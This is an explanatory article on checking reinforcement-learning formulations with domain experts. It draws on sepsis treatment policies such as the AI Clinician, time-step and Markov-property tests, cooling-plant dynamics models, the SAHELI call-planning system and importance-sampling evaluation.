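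With six extra numbers in the state, the average share of flaws found over 20 runs rose from 75.2% to 85.3%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (59.4–90.9% and 76.7–94.0%), and by a rough calculation from them, the change could be anywhere from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 28. The experiment tested only state design, and it suggests that the extra numbers probably helped.

In that case the program's designers had the missing information and merged it. Often nobody has it. A network defender, for example, can't see which passwords an attacker has already stolen. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 cybersecurity papers and found clear problems with partial observability in 20 and lesser problems in another 20. Eight of those 40 acknowledged the problem but did nothing to reduce it.

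### Why "never treat" can look best

A missing variable is most harmful when it is a confounder, meaning that it influenced both the staff's decision and the outcome. For example, a hospital might have records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Physicians treated most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
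|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

If the state leaves out severity, the program learns only from the bottom row, where 33% of treated patients and 18% of untreated patients died. The best policy then seems to be never to treat, with 180 deaths expected among the next 1,000 patients. But the first two rows show that treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. Treating nobody would lead to 0.5 × 500 + 0.1 × 500 = 300 deaths, and treating everybody would lead to 0.4 × 500 + 0.05 × 500 = 225. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a million such patients would give the same percentages in the bottom row.

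The corrected figures are right only if severity is the sole confounder. If physicians also chose the sickest of the severe cases for treatment, the treatment works better than it appears to in the table.

A program can have every measure of severity in its data and still be biased towards inaction if its clusters mix severe and mild cases. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), a retrospective study, reports that clusters of unlike patients biased the learned policies in this way. The team reduced the bias by giving more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatments and outcomes, which made the patients within each cluster more alike.

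Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar result with a different cause. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. With almost no data on comparable untreated patients, the algorithm could rate minimal treatment above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results. In the table, this would mean 500 treated severe patients and an empty cell for untreated ones. Adding severity to the state can't fill that cell. A physician can see at once that the advice is dangerous, and a researcher can count how few similar patients received the recommended treatment.

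Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can show that the records contain every confounder, so they recommend asking clinicians whether the state is missing anything important. A useful way is to pick two similar patients and ask, "Why did you treat this one and not that one?" Any reason that also affects survival is a confounder and belongs in the state, unlike a reason such as which of two equivalent drugs the pharmacy had in stock.

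### Whether the recorded action happened

A drug entry in a hospital database may refer to an order, a scheduled dose or a dose that a nurse gave. MIMIC, a public database that many sepsis studies use, has a table of drug administrations called *emar*. Its documentation lists separate times for when staff scheduled a dose, gave it and documented it. Entries can read "Delayed" or "Not Given", so a researcher who counts every row as a dose trains the program on treatments that nobody received.

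An order can also enter the record after the treatment has started. *The Generalizability of a Medication Administration Discrepancy Detection System* describes a nurse changing an infusion rate 76 minutes before the new order appeared in the record. The physician had given the order aloud at the bedside. In the order data, the patient would seem to respond to the new rate before it began.

In *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues (2026) compared electronic records with the settings on bedside infusion pumps and ventilators. A researcher read the settings for 27 patients at a children's hospital in Indianapolis in June 2025. The ventilator mode matched 95.5% of the time. Drug infusions matched only 30.8% of the time in the table of orders and 31.4% in the table of administrations. For norepinephrine, a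 vasopressor, the median error rate was 100% in both tables.

The study was small, and it required doses to match exactly even when the nearest entry was up to 24 hours from the bedside reading. Many mismatches may therefore be errors of timing rather than dose, but a program that learns how patients respond to a drug needs accurate timing. In the administration table, 88% of the errors were drugs running without an entry or entries for drugs that weren't running.

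A nurse and a researcher can check the recorded doses together by following about 20 of them from the order to the pump. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* treats the pump's data as the true record of what a patient received. If those data are available, the researcher should train the system on them. Otherwise, the nurse can explain which table for each drug is closer to what patients received.

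The list of actions can also be too short. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a program to decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the actions. An expert can find such a gap by saying what she would do for a patient if she could do anything, then checking whether the program has that option.

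The expert should also say whether the staff or equipment can carry out each action as the program assumes. A recommendation to start a vasopressor immediately may be impossible to follow if the patient has no suitable intravenous line. If something can change an action before it takes effect, as the building management system did at Luo and colleagues' cooling plants, the log should record both the requested action and the one that took effect.

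### What a four-hour step hides

The AI Clinician and most later sepsis programs divide a patient's stay into 4-hour steps. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, describe how these programs define an action as the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each step. A litre of fluid given in twenty minutes is therefore the same action as a litre spread over four hours, and a high vasopressor dose for ten minutes is the same as a high dose throughout. But a physician might give the fast litre in an emergency and the slow one to a stable patient. A patient who needs a high vasopressor dose for the full four hours is also probably much sicker than one who needs it for ten minutes.

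Fixed steps can also reverse cause and effect in the data. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is normal all morning and jumps at 13:10, and a nurse raises the insulin rate at 13:20. With 4-hour steps starting at 8:00 and 12:00, both events fall in the second step. Researchers often pair the actions in one step with the measurements from the step before, so that the program can't use readings taken after the action. The nurse then appears to have raised the insulin in response to normal readings, and the blood sugar appears to have jumped afterward.

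Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, looked for such reversals in real intensive care records. They found all the cases where an insulin adjustment followed a blood sugar reading, then divided the records into steps of one to four hours. This reversed the order of the reading and the adjustment in more than 70% of cases, and longer steps caused more reversals. Averaging within steps also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

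Frost and colleagues then measured the effect on learned policies in a simulator with 30 virtual diabetes patients, where decisions came at irregular intervals. Policies trained on the original timings controlled blood sugar best. All those trained on 4-hour steps did worse than the policy that had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timings. On data with 2-hour or 4-hour steps, the standard retrospective evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the baseline for policies that actually matched the baseline or fell below it.

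Shorter steps don't always solve the problem. Frost and colleagues also filled in the data so that a decision seemed to occur every ten minutes, and most of the programs trained on it failed to beat the baseline. A program trained this way chooses doses as if it could correct them ten minutes later, but on a ward the nurse may not be back for two hours. Decision times in the simulation were random, which is probably an important difference from a hospital, where staff tend to act sooner when a patient gets worse.

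In a retrospective study of 18,377 intensive care stays, Sun and Tang compared sepsis policies with time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. With their more stable training method, the 1-hour and 2-hour policies did best overall, but the differences were small. On test data with 4-hour steps, all four policies had estimated survival rates between 94.4% and 94.9%, compared with 94.1% for the clinicians. All the test data had fixed steps, so the comparison may have missed the kind of harm that Frost and colleagues found.

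Short steps also make a policy harder to evaluate from old records. The policy makes more decisions per patient, so fewer past patients received treatment that resembles its advice throughout. Sun and Tang's test set had roughly 2,750 stays, but their estimates rested on the equivalent of over 300 patients with 8-hour steps and about 50 or fewer with 1-hour steps. Frost and colleagues recommend instead keeping the natural times of decisions and giving the algorithm the length of each interval. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach, called a *semi-Markov* formulation, for learning from old medical records.

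### Data checks a researcher can run

Some faults in a state leave traces in the data. Xu and Chen (2021), in *A Validation Tool for Designing Reinforcement Learning Environments*, propose checking two properties before training:

1. At least one variable in the state helps to predict the reward.
2. At least one of those variables also responds to the actions.

Their tool first trains models to predict the next state and the reward. It then replaces one variable at a time with its average and measures how much worse the reward predictions become. To find out whether a variable responds to the actions, it shuffles the actions and measures how much the predicted next state changes. In the underfloor heating example, the room temperature should pass both checks. The clock passes only the first, because the penalty for a cold room applies only in the morning but the heating can't change the time.

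The tool looks only one step ahead, so it could report that heating has no effect. A floor that heats slowly hardly changes the room temperature in ten minutes. A heating engineer would recognise that the delay caused this result.

The tool can also pass a formulation that gives an agent nothing to learn. Xu and Chen tested it in seven simple simulated environments and got the result they expected each time. In one, a hidden factor determined the reward and also influenced the state. The actions changed the state but not the reward, so no choice of actions was better than another. The tool still found both properties, as predicted, because the state predicted the reward. Xu and Chen also assume that the data come from random actions, which rules out most medical records.

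Facebook had built a similar screening tool into Horizon, the platform it used to train programs that send notifications and stream videos. According to *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2019), the tool also checks whether the state and the actions help to predict the next state. If no state variable helps, the task is probably not sequential. If the actions don't help, the engineers need to look again at the list of actions. Gauci and colleagues report that the tool caught many badly defined problems in practice, but they give no count and don't expect it to catch every kind.

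Researchers suggest dropping variables that don't improve the predictions. An expert should review those variables before they are dropped, because their importance is measured as an average across patients. A drug allergy affects few patients, so removing that variable hardly changes the average error, but physicians need to know about the allergy before prescribing.

Neither tool tests the Markov property. If a state has this property, earlier readings shouldn't improve a prediction once the model has the current state and action. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, turns this idea into a score:

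score = (error without history − error with history) / error without history

Mysore's score is the fraction by which adding the last few readings cuts the prediction error. A cut from 0.04 to 0.03 gives a score of 0.25, and the score is 0 if history doesn't help. Mysore first removes everything that a flexible model can predict from the current reading and action, then calculates the score on what is left. He tested this by adding sensor noise to simulated tasks. As the noise became more persistent, the score rose in 7 of 16 combinations of task and algorithm and fell in 8. In simple tasks with few readings, the flexible model had already removed the pattern that the score was meant to detect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a state is adequate.

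In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test of the Markov property and used it to choose how much history to include in the state. They applied it to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes, with hourly insulin decisions and a state made up of blood sugar, food and exercise. The test rejected the Markov property when the state held one, two or three hours of data, but not four (p = 0.068, against a threshold of 0.01). In a retrospective evaluation, the policy using four hours had the best estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. The policy using eight hours came close at −54.9, and there were only six patients, so the best number of hours is uncertain.

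A diabetes specialist could explain the result, since injected insulin keeps working for several hours. She might also suggest a better variable, a single estimate of how much insulin is still active, which could replace most of the history.

If the test rejects the property however much history the state includes, Shi and colleagues conclude that something important is hidden. The test can't identify what it is, so the researcher has to go back to the expert's list. Passing the test doesn't rule out confounding. Suppose a physician reacts to a brief, unrecorded change in a patient's breathing that is unrelated to earlier changes. The change affects both her decision and the outcome, but past readings contain no trace of it, so adding history doesn't improve the predictions and the state passes.

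### Adding variables, using history or limiting the system

When a physician names a fact missing from the state, researchers can add it, but each addition leaves fewer examples per state. The AI Clinician had about ten examples for each combination of patient cluster and treatment. Splitting every cluster by three more yes-or-no facts would create eight times as many combinations, with little more than one example for each. This is less of a problem for neural networks because they can learn from similar cases, but they still need enough cases to tell which variables matter.

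Adding a variable can also remove the comparisons that the program learns from. If the variable almost perfectly predicts which treatment physicians choose, nearly all patients with the same value received the same treatment, so the records contain too few comparisons to show which treatment works better for them. Including the variable is still better because it reveals this problem, and leaving it out would hide a confounder.

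The expert should rank the facts she uses to decide instead of only listing them. Facts that would change her decision and also affect the outcome come first. The researcher then has to confirm that each fact will be available when the decision is made. For example, a blood test result may be recorded under the time when the nurse took the sample, although it arrived an hour later. A program trained with that timestamp would rely on results that won't have arrived yet when it is in use.

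Past observations can make up for an unmeasured variable if they reflect it. McFadden and colleagues suggest adding recent observations to the state or using a network with memory. When Mysore hid part of the state in a simulated pole-balancing task, performance dropped, but giving the policy past observations as well restored it fully. Sun and Tang used a network that compresses a patient's whole history into 128 numbers. These may keep more information than a cluster does, but a physician can't interpret them directly and has to check them by comparing pairs of patients. Shi and colleagues warn that including too much history makes a policy noisy.

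If a fact is missing and history can't replace it, the team can limit where the system acts. Sun and Tang's algorithm considers only treatments that clinicians gave often enough in similar states, which prevents advice like "never treat the sickest patients" when no data support it. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* labels treatments as accepted, rejected or unobserved, so a physician can see where the records offer no guidance. Neither method corrects for a confounder, because a common treatment can still look better or worse in the data than it is.

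The team can also exclude whole groups of patients, but the system can apply such a rule only if its data identify those patients. Suppose physicians hold back fluids when a patient's lungs sound wet, but nobody records the sound. The system then can't exclude these patients. Either someone at the bedside has to listen and switch off its advice, or the hospital has to start recording the finding before it uses the system.

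## Checking predicted dynamics by reading simulated trajectories

Many programs that learn from old records first estimate a dynamics model and then search for the policy that earns the highest return in that model. The AI Clinician, the sepsis program described earlier, works this way. For each combination of its 750 patient clusters and 25 treatments, its model contains the probabilities of moving to each cluster, to survival and to death. That makes about 14 million probabilities, too many for a physician to check one at a time. But she can read a simulated patient's stay and judge whether real patients behave that way.

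Ji and colleagues turned this idea into a method called *trajectory inspection*. They tried it retrospectively on their reconstruction of the AI Clinician, using records of 20,090 intensive care admissions.

### Choosing which patients to simulate

A physician has time to read only a few roll-outs, so the method starts with the cases most likely to expose a fault:

1. The researcher selects cases where the policy recommends much more aggressive treatment than physicians gave, or where the model predicts a much better outcome than the patient had.
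2. Starting from the patient's recorded state, the researcher runs the new policy in the model several times.
3. A physician reads these roll-outs beside the patient's real measurements, treatments and clinical notes, and points out anything implausible.
4. The researcher turns each suspicion into a question about the whole dataset and calculates the answer.

Ji and colleagues looked for surprisingly aggressive treatment by listing the clusters where clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time. From these 15 clusters, they picked one where the recommended doses were far above the usual ones. To find surprisingly good outcomes, they ran five roll-outs for each test patient and looked for starting states where the simulated patients did much better than the real ones.

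A policy that really saved lives would also produce cases like these, so a physician has to read the notes to tell whether a case reflects a real improvement or a fault.

### A surgery patient and a lung cancer patient

The first patient had come to intensive care after heart bypass surgery. Staff gave her fluids and vasopressors about eight hours into her stay, and by 20 hours they had stopped or greatly reduced both. Her scans had shown signs of fluid in the lungs, and staff were soon giving her drugs to remove fluid. She went home five days after the operation.

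Ji and colleagues started the roll-outs at the 20-hour mark. For patients in her cluster, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor and 30 ml of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the drip open. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. For a patient who was recovering well, this treatment would probably have raised the risk of fluid in the lungs.

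The simulated results were also strange. Two of the five simulated patients left intensive care within four hours of receiving these drugs, and most left while still on a vasopressor. Physicians normally stop the drug and observe the patient before discharge from intensive care. Vasopressors act within half an hour, but the simulated blood pressure hardly changed at the next step. In one roll-out, it did not rise until about eight hours after a dose five times as high.

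The second patient had collapsed. Scans showed a large amount of fluid around his right lung and a mass that turned out to be advanced lung cancer. He improved when staff drained more than a litre of fluid, and they began withdrawing his vasopressors after 44 hours. But the tumour remained, and twelve days after the recorded trajectory ended, he was receiving only comfort care. He died soon afterwards.

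All five of the model's roll-outs from the lung cancer patient's starting state ended in survival to 90 days. Two of the simulated patients left after four hours and another after 12. A physician who has read the notes can't believe this prediction, because the policy controls only fluids and vasopressors, which can't cure lung cancer. The model could predict survival because the state contained too little information about underlying illnesses. Ji and colleagues add that the patient's doctors may already have been aiming for comfort, while the program was still maximising survival.

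### Why the simulated patients left early

Early departures could come from the model or from the new policy. To separate the two, Ji and colleagues ran the clinicians' own policy in the model. Under that policy, a good model should reproduce the records it was built from. Lengths of stay were roughly bell-shaped in the records, but in the simulation short stays were the most common and longer ones became steadily rarer.

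The cause was in the data preparation, where the AI Clinician's code cuts every record at 20 steps and attaches the patient's final outcome to the last remaining step. If a patient is still in critical condition at step 20 and survives to 90 days, the processed record looks as if she left intensive care at step 20. The clusters don't include the number of steps that have passed, so the model can't learn that these false departures happen only at step 20, and it predicts some of them earlier. Ji and colleagues compared the predicted chance of a stay ending before step 20 with the real one and found that the prediction was too high.

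Suppose, as an extreme example, that all patients belong to one cluster and stay longer than 20 steps. After the cut, each record has 20 steps and ends with the patient leaving, so the model learns a 5% chance of leaving at every step. In the simulation, 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of patients leave within the first five steps (20 hours), although no real patient did. The average simulated stay is 1/0.05 = 20 steps, the same as in the shortened records.

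Comparing averages can't detect this fault. Komorowski and colleagues had compared averages in their 2019 reply to critics and called the results very accurate. They simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy and found an average stay of 14.51 steps, against 14.42 in the data. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data.

Their figures do contain a sign of the problem. They simulated patients in batches of 2,500, and the reported standard deviation of 0.23 steps seems to measure the variation between batch averages. An average of 2,500 stays varies about 50 times less than single stays, so the single simulated stays would have had a standard deviation of about 11.5 steps, compared with 3.75 in the data.

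The general test is therefore to run the old policy in the model and compare whole distributions from the simulated trajectories with those from the records. The expert chooses what to compare because she knows which patterns matter. For sepsis, she might choose the length of stay, the dose at discharge, the lowest blood pressure and the time between a dose and a response. The researcher then draws two histograms of each quantity, one from the records and one from the model, preferably using patients the model was not trained on.

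After finding the false departures, the team can mark the cut-off stays as unfinished so that the model doesn't count step 20 as a discharge. The team then needs another way to account for those patients' final outcomes.

### Patients who left on vasopressors

The physician also suspected that patients in the model left intensive care while still on vasopressors. Ji and colleagues counted how often this happened in stays that patients survived. They defined a large dose as one in the upper half of nonzero doses.

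| Stays ending in survival | Any vasopressor in the last step | Large dose in the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Real patients who were discharged | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Real patients whose records the code cut at 20 steps | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated patients under the new policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Recording only the highest dose in each 4-hour step may be part of the cause. A patient who came off the drug early in her last step has the same recorded dose as one who left on a full dose, so the model can learn that patients on vasopressors sometimes go home and do well. Ending trajectories at 20 steps adds more misleading examples, because many of the patients cut off there were still in treatment.

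But even the figure for the cut-off records is far from 52.8%. Some of the gap must come from the new policy, which prescribes vasopressors much more often than clinicians do. Running the clinicians' policy in the model and counting again would show how much of the gap comes from the model alone, but Ji and colleagues don't report that result.

### Six survivors out of six

The policy recommended high doses for the surgery patient based on the records of six people. Her cluster appeared 632 times in the training data. Clinicians gave the usual treatment, 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived. They gave the policy's recommended treatment 6 times, and all 6 patients survived.

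Suppose an algorithm scores each treatment by its average final reward, with 100 for survival and −100 for death. The rare treatment scores 100 and the usual one scores (148 × 100 − 13 × 100)/161 ≈ 84, so the algorithm picks the rare one if it ignores how many patients received each. The real program works from one step to the next and doesn't score final outcomes directly, but Ji and colleagues report that it learned the same preference.

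Six patients are too few to support it. If a treatment has a death rate of m, the chance that six patients in a row survive is (1 − m)⁶. This chance falls to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

All six patients given the rare treatment survived, which is compatible with a death rate of up to about 39% (a one-sided 95% bound). The observed rate for the usual treatment was 8%. If both treatments had a true death rate of 8%, all six would still survive about 60% of the time. The six patients may also have differed from the others in ways the cluster doesn't capture.

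Searching for the best treatment makes the problem worse. Suppose a cluster has ten rare treatments, each given to six patients and each with a true death rate of 16%, twice that of the usual treatment. There is about a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will show no deaths, and the algorithm will choose it. The AI Clinician's code drops treatments that clinicians gave fewer than five times in a cluster, but five survivals out of five are even weaker evidence than six out of six.

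Ji and colleagues then checked how common this was. They examined the 100 clusters where clinicians chose the recommended treatment least often, which contained 26.2% of the steps in the training data. These clusters had an average of 6.4 observations of the recommended treatment and 154.5 of the clinicians' most frequent choice. In 99 of the clusters, clinicians usually gave no vasopressor. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of those 99, including a large dose in 49.

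Small samples can make any rare treatment look good, and 20 of the program's 25 treatments include a vasopressor. This may explain why the errors were mostly towards more drugs. An algorithm that picked treatments at random would recommend a vasopressor 80% of the time, which is not far from 87 out of 100.

One remedy is to rank treatments by the lowest survival rate reasonably consistent with the data. With the same 95% bound, survival is at least 61% for the rare treatment and at least about 87% for the usual one, so the usual treatment ranks higher. A physician can do a rougher version of this check by asking how many patients each recommendation is based on.

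### Anecdotes and blind spots

Jeter and colleagues had earlier criticised Komorowski and colleagues using a single trajectory, produced by a different model. Komorowski and colleagues objected to judging a program by one patient, replying that they did not believe in "proof-by-example" because living systems always produce outliers. They also asked about the patient's clinical context. Trajectory inspection partly addresses these concerns, because the physician reads the notes and the researcher then tests each suspicion on all the data. Ji and colleagues accept that the two cases alone don't prove that anything is wrong with the model.

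The slow response of blood pressure is still only anecdotal, because the researchers didn't test for it across the dataset. It could have a fairly harmless explanation. The simulated blood pressure is the median of the patient's cluster, so changes too small to move her to another cluster don't appear.

The selection rules also find only policies that treat too much and models that predict overly good outcomes. They might miss a policy that withholds treatment from the sickest patients, as some that Gottesman and colleagues trained did. A team should therefore add cases where the policy omits a treatment that nearly all similar patients received, along with a few chosen at random. The method also needs a model that can produce roll-outs, and some programs learn a policy without one.

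A physician can easily miss an error in frequency, such as a model producing too many short roll-outs. Some patients do leave intensive care after 12 hours, so a single short roll-out can look reasonable. She can see the excess only in the histogram of roll-out lengths.

### Simulators built from physics

Engineers often build simulators from known equations, and there are long-established methods for checking simulators with experts. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) describes several. To test *face validity*, researchers ask people who know the real system whether the model and its behaviour are reasonable. In a *sensitivity analysis*, researchers change one input at a time and check whether the output responds as the real system would. Experts usually know the direction of the response, and often its rough size. Researchers can also test extreme conditions.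 For example, a simulated factory with no materials should produce nothing.

Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, ran checks of this kind on a simulated cooling plant. The water got colder when they turned on more chillers or cooling towers, and the chillers used more power when they raised the outside temperature. These checks are easy to pass. A harder one tested whether the simulator reproduced a pattern experts know, that two chillers sometimes use less energy than one even when one could do the job. In the simulator, one chiller used less energy in mild conditions and two used less in demanding ones, and data from a real plant showed the same switch.

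The comparison is better evidence for the pattern than for the exact switching point, because Chervonyi and colleagues plotted simulated power against outside temperature but real power against the building's cooling demand. They say their checks are not exhaustive, and they had not yet connected the simulator to a real plant.

Sargent also describes a stricter test, which he calls a Turing test, in which experts try to tell the real system's output from the model's. For a sepsis model, a physician could compare 20 pairs of stays, each with one real and one simulated patient, and pick the simulated one. Both should appear in the same format, with the real measurements also reduced to cluster medians. The simulated patients should be treated under the clinicians' policy, because otherwise she may identify them by their unusual treatment instead of judging the dynamics.

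If the expert only guesses, she will get about ten of the 20 pairs right, and 15 or more just 2% of the time. A score of 15 or more is good evidence that she can see a difference, but a lower score is poor evidence that the model is sound. Even if she can identify the simulated patient in 65% of pairs, she will score below 15 about three times in four. Sargent calls the chance of accepting an invalid model the *model user's risk* and says it must be kept small. Using more pairs reduces this risk. The researcher should also ask what made her suspicious each time, because her reasons may reveal a fault in the model even when she scores below 15.

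Experts can also accept a model too easily. Law (2022), in *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, warns that an impressive 3-D animation can persuade people to trust a model whose assumptions are wrong. He also expects experts to be wrong about some things, and advises asking at least two about any important part of the system. In one of his projects, on a transport system, experts found that a significant share of the assumptions from the company's head office were wrong.

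In *Face Validation in Large-Scale Simulation Projects*, Öztürk recommends that experts propose test scenarios and set tolerances before they see any results. For example, they might agree that a simulated sonar bearing may differ from the true one by up to three degrees. Choosing scenarios and tolerances in advance makes it harder to excuse a poor result. Öztürk also reports that experts often don't explain their judgments, and that the literature advises against relying on face validity alone.

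### A cooling model that ignored its own controls

The cooling project run by DeepMind, Google and Trane shows how experts can use their knowledge to test the dynamics of a system in live use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies it as two live field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of either plant, so they trained a model on plant records to predict energy use and other results from sensor readings and settings.

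The first models predicted well, but their predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed in its records, and a model could achieve a low error from the sensor readings alone. But the program chose its actions by comparing their predicted effects, so it had no basis for choosing a setting that didn't affect the prediction.

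To detect this fault, the team wrote down how energy use and other results should respond to particular settings. For example, experts knew that running too many chillers wastes energy when demand is low. The researchers estimated the size of the effect from records with similar weather. Two chillers used more power than one at a demand of about 200 tons of cooling (roughly 700 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons.

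The team collected a few dozen relationships like this and turned them into automatic tests. Each test took one recorded moment, changed only one setting, and compared the model's predicted change with the expected one. The average error across the tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

Luo and colleagues had to change the model for it to pass the tests. They kept only 50 of the 176 available measurements and gave different predictions separate sets of inputs, accepting that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The model still hadn't learned how the number of pumps on the cooling-tower side affected energy use. The old controller's records varied too little to show this effect, so they discarded them and trained only on data from their own program, which had tried a wider range of settings, even though the old records were about ten times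 larger.

The program also had some protection against errors from small samples. Luo and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and measured how much their predictions differed. Except when it was deliberately exploring, the program penalized actions on which the networks disagreed, so it chose an action with little data only if the predicted result was clearly better.

The energy savings at the two sites don't show how much the tests contributed, because there wasn't time to run the system with and without them. The tests could also be wrong, because some expected effects came partly from the old records. If the researchers failed to separate a setting's effect from the weather's, the test would contain the same mistake. An engineer who knows which way the effect should go can catch the worst of these errors.

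### When a better fit doesn't lead to better decisions

SAHELI, a system for planning health workers' phone calls in India, has a much simpler dynamics model. In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe how they built SAHELI with ARMMAN, a non-profit that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many women stop listening, and health workers can phone only a few of them each week. SAHELI went live in April 2022 and chose whom to call in a programme that reached over 350,000 mothers.

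Each week, the model classes a woman as engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. A neural network uses details from her registration, such as age, income and education, to predict how likely she is to switch between these states with and without a call.

The model assumes that only the current week matters, but the data contradict this. In *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World*, Danassis, Verma and colleagues (2023) compared how well models with different amounts of history fitted ARMMAN's records. Compared with one week of history, two weeks improved the fit by about 10% and seven weeks by up to 23%. They seem to have measured the fit on the same records they used to estimate the models, which favours longer histories, so the true improvement is probably somewhat smaller.

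Verma and colleagues ran a randomised trial to compare two ways of training the two-state model. One network learned to predict the women's behaviour as accurately as possible. The other learned to produce the call list with the best estimated results on past records. The trial assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups, one for each network and one that received no calls. For six weeks, health workers called 300 women a week in each network's group.

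The team measured how far listening fell below its starting level and added up the losses over the weeks. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of engagement. Calls chosen with the first network prevented 181 of these losses, or about 10%, while calls chosen with the second prevented 560, or just over 31%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the quality of the decisions matters more than the accuracy of the predictions.

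This result helps a team decide which errors in the dynamics to look for first, although it doesn't make any of them safe to ignore. SAHELI's choices depend on how much a call changes a woman's listening. A model can predict most women's listening accurately and still be wrong about the effect of a call, much as the early cooling models predicted energy use well without learning how the settings affected it. Verma and colleagues report that ARMMAN had to be equally involved in checking the system's outputs, and that the problems they found together led to better documentation and stricter test goals.

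## Testing recommendations with experts before deployment

A policy can give bad advice even when its state, reward and dynamics have each passed a check, so the team also has to test the recommendations. In medicine, this usually starts with old records. Testing on records takes few resources and harms nobody, but the score depends on the formulation the team is trying to check.

### Scoring a policy on old records

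*Weighted importance sampling* is a widely used method of off-policy evaluation. It estimates how patients would have done under a new policy by looking at those who happened to receive the treatments it recommends. If clinicians rarely gave those treatments to similar patients, the few who got them have to stand in for many others, so they count for more. Each patient's weight is a product with one factor per decision:

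w = (p₁/c₁) × (p₂/c₂) × …

Here p is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received at that step, and c is the probability that clinicians would choose it for a patient in the same state. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns G:

V = (sum of w × G) / (sum of w)

Suppose ten patients each had two treatment decisions, and the return is 100 for survival and −100 for death. The new policy recommends one treatment at each decision, so p is 1 for that treatment and 0 for any other. Six patients received a different treatment at least once, so their weight is 0 and the result depends only on the other four.

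| Patient | Clinicians' probabilities | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 | −100 |
| D | 0.1 and 0.5 | 20 | 100 |

The estimate is (400 + 400 − 400 + 2,000)/32 = 75, which corresponds to 87.5% survival. If patient D had died, it would have been −50, or 25% survival. The *effective sample size* warns of this problem:

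(sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 32² / (3 × 4² + 20²) ≈ 2.3

The ten records therefore contain about as much information as two or three patients treated under the new policy.

Long stays make the problem much worse, because a policy that agrees with clinicians on 70% of decisions agrees on all 13 decisions of a typical sepsis stay only about 1% of the time. Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned sepsis policy retrospectively on 3,855 patients, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 were not typical patients, since their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched the treatment given throughout the stay for only 167 patients.

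The calculation also assumes that the state is defined correctly, because c is the clinicians' probability for patients in the same state. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 patients, clinicians treated most severe cases and few mild ones, and 25.5% of all patients died. If the state leaves out severity, every untreated patient has a weight of 2, and "never treat" has an estimated death rate of 18%, which is better than the clinicians' rate. If the state includes severity, the same records and formula give untreated severe patients a weight of 5 and untreated mild ones 1.25, and the estimate rises to 30%, which is worse.

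The reward also carries over to the estimate. If the reward gives 100 points to a survivor who needs dialysis for life, the estimate does too, and a policy isn't penalized for causing more kidney failure.

A physician can still catch some errors by converting a policy's estimated value into a death rate. Gottesman and colleagues used a discount of 0.95 per step, so survival after 13 steps was worth about 51 points at the start. In one estimate, they used a dynamics model and got a value of about 70 for the learned policy. That value would require every patient to survive and stays to be about half as long.

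### The policy of giving no drugs

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the AI Clinician's published results, a policy of never giving any drugs oddly scored higher than what the clinicians did in most versions of the model. The original team had built 500 versions and scored four policies on each: the clinicians' own, the program's, a random one and the no-drug one.

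Jeter and colleagues attributed the result to both the patient sample and the evaluation method. Many of the patients were fairly healthy, since nearly two-thirds had never received a vasopressor. Importance sampling also ignores patients whose treatment differed from the policy's advice, so a patient who died despite good care counts against the clinicians but not against a policy that would have treated her differently.

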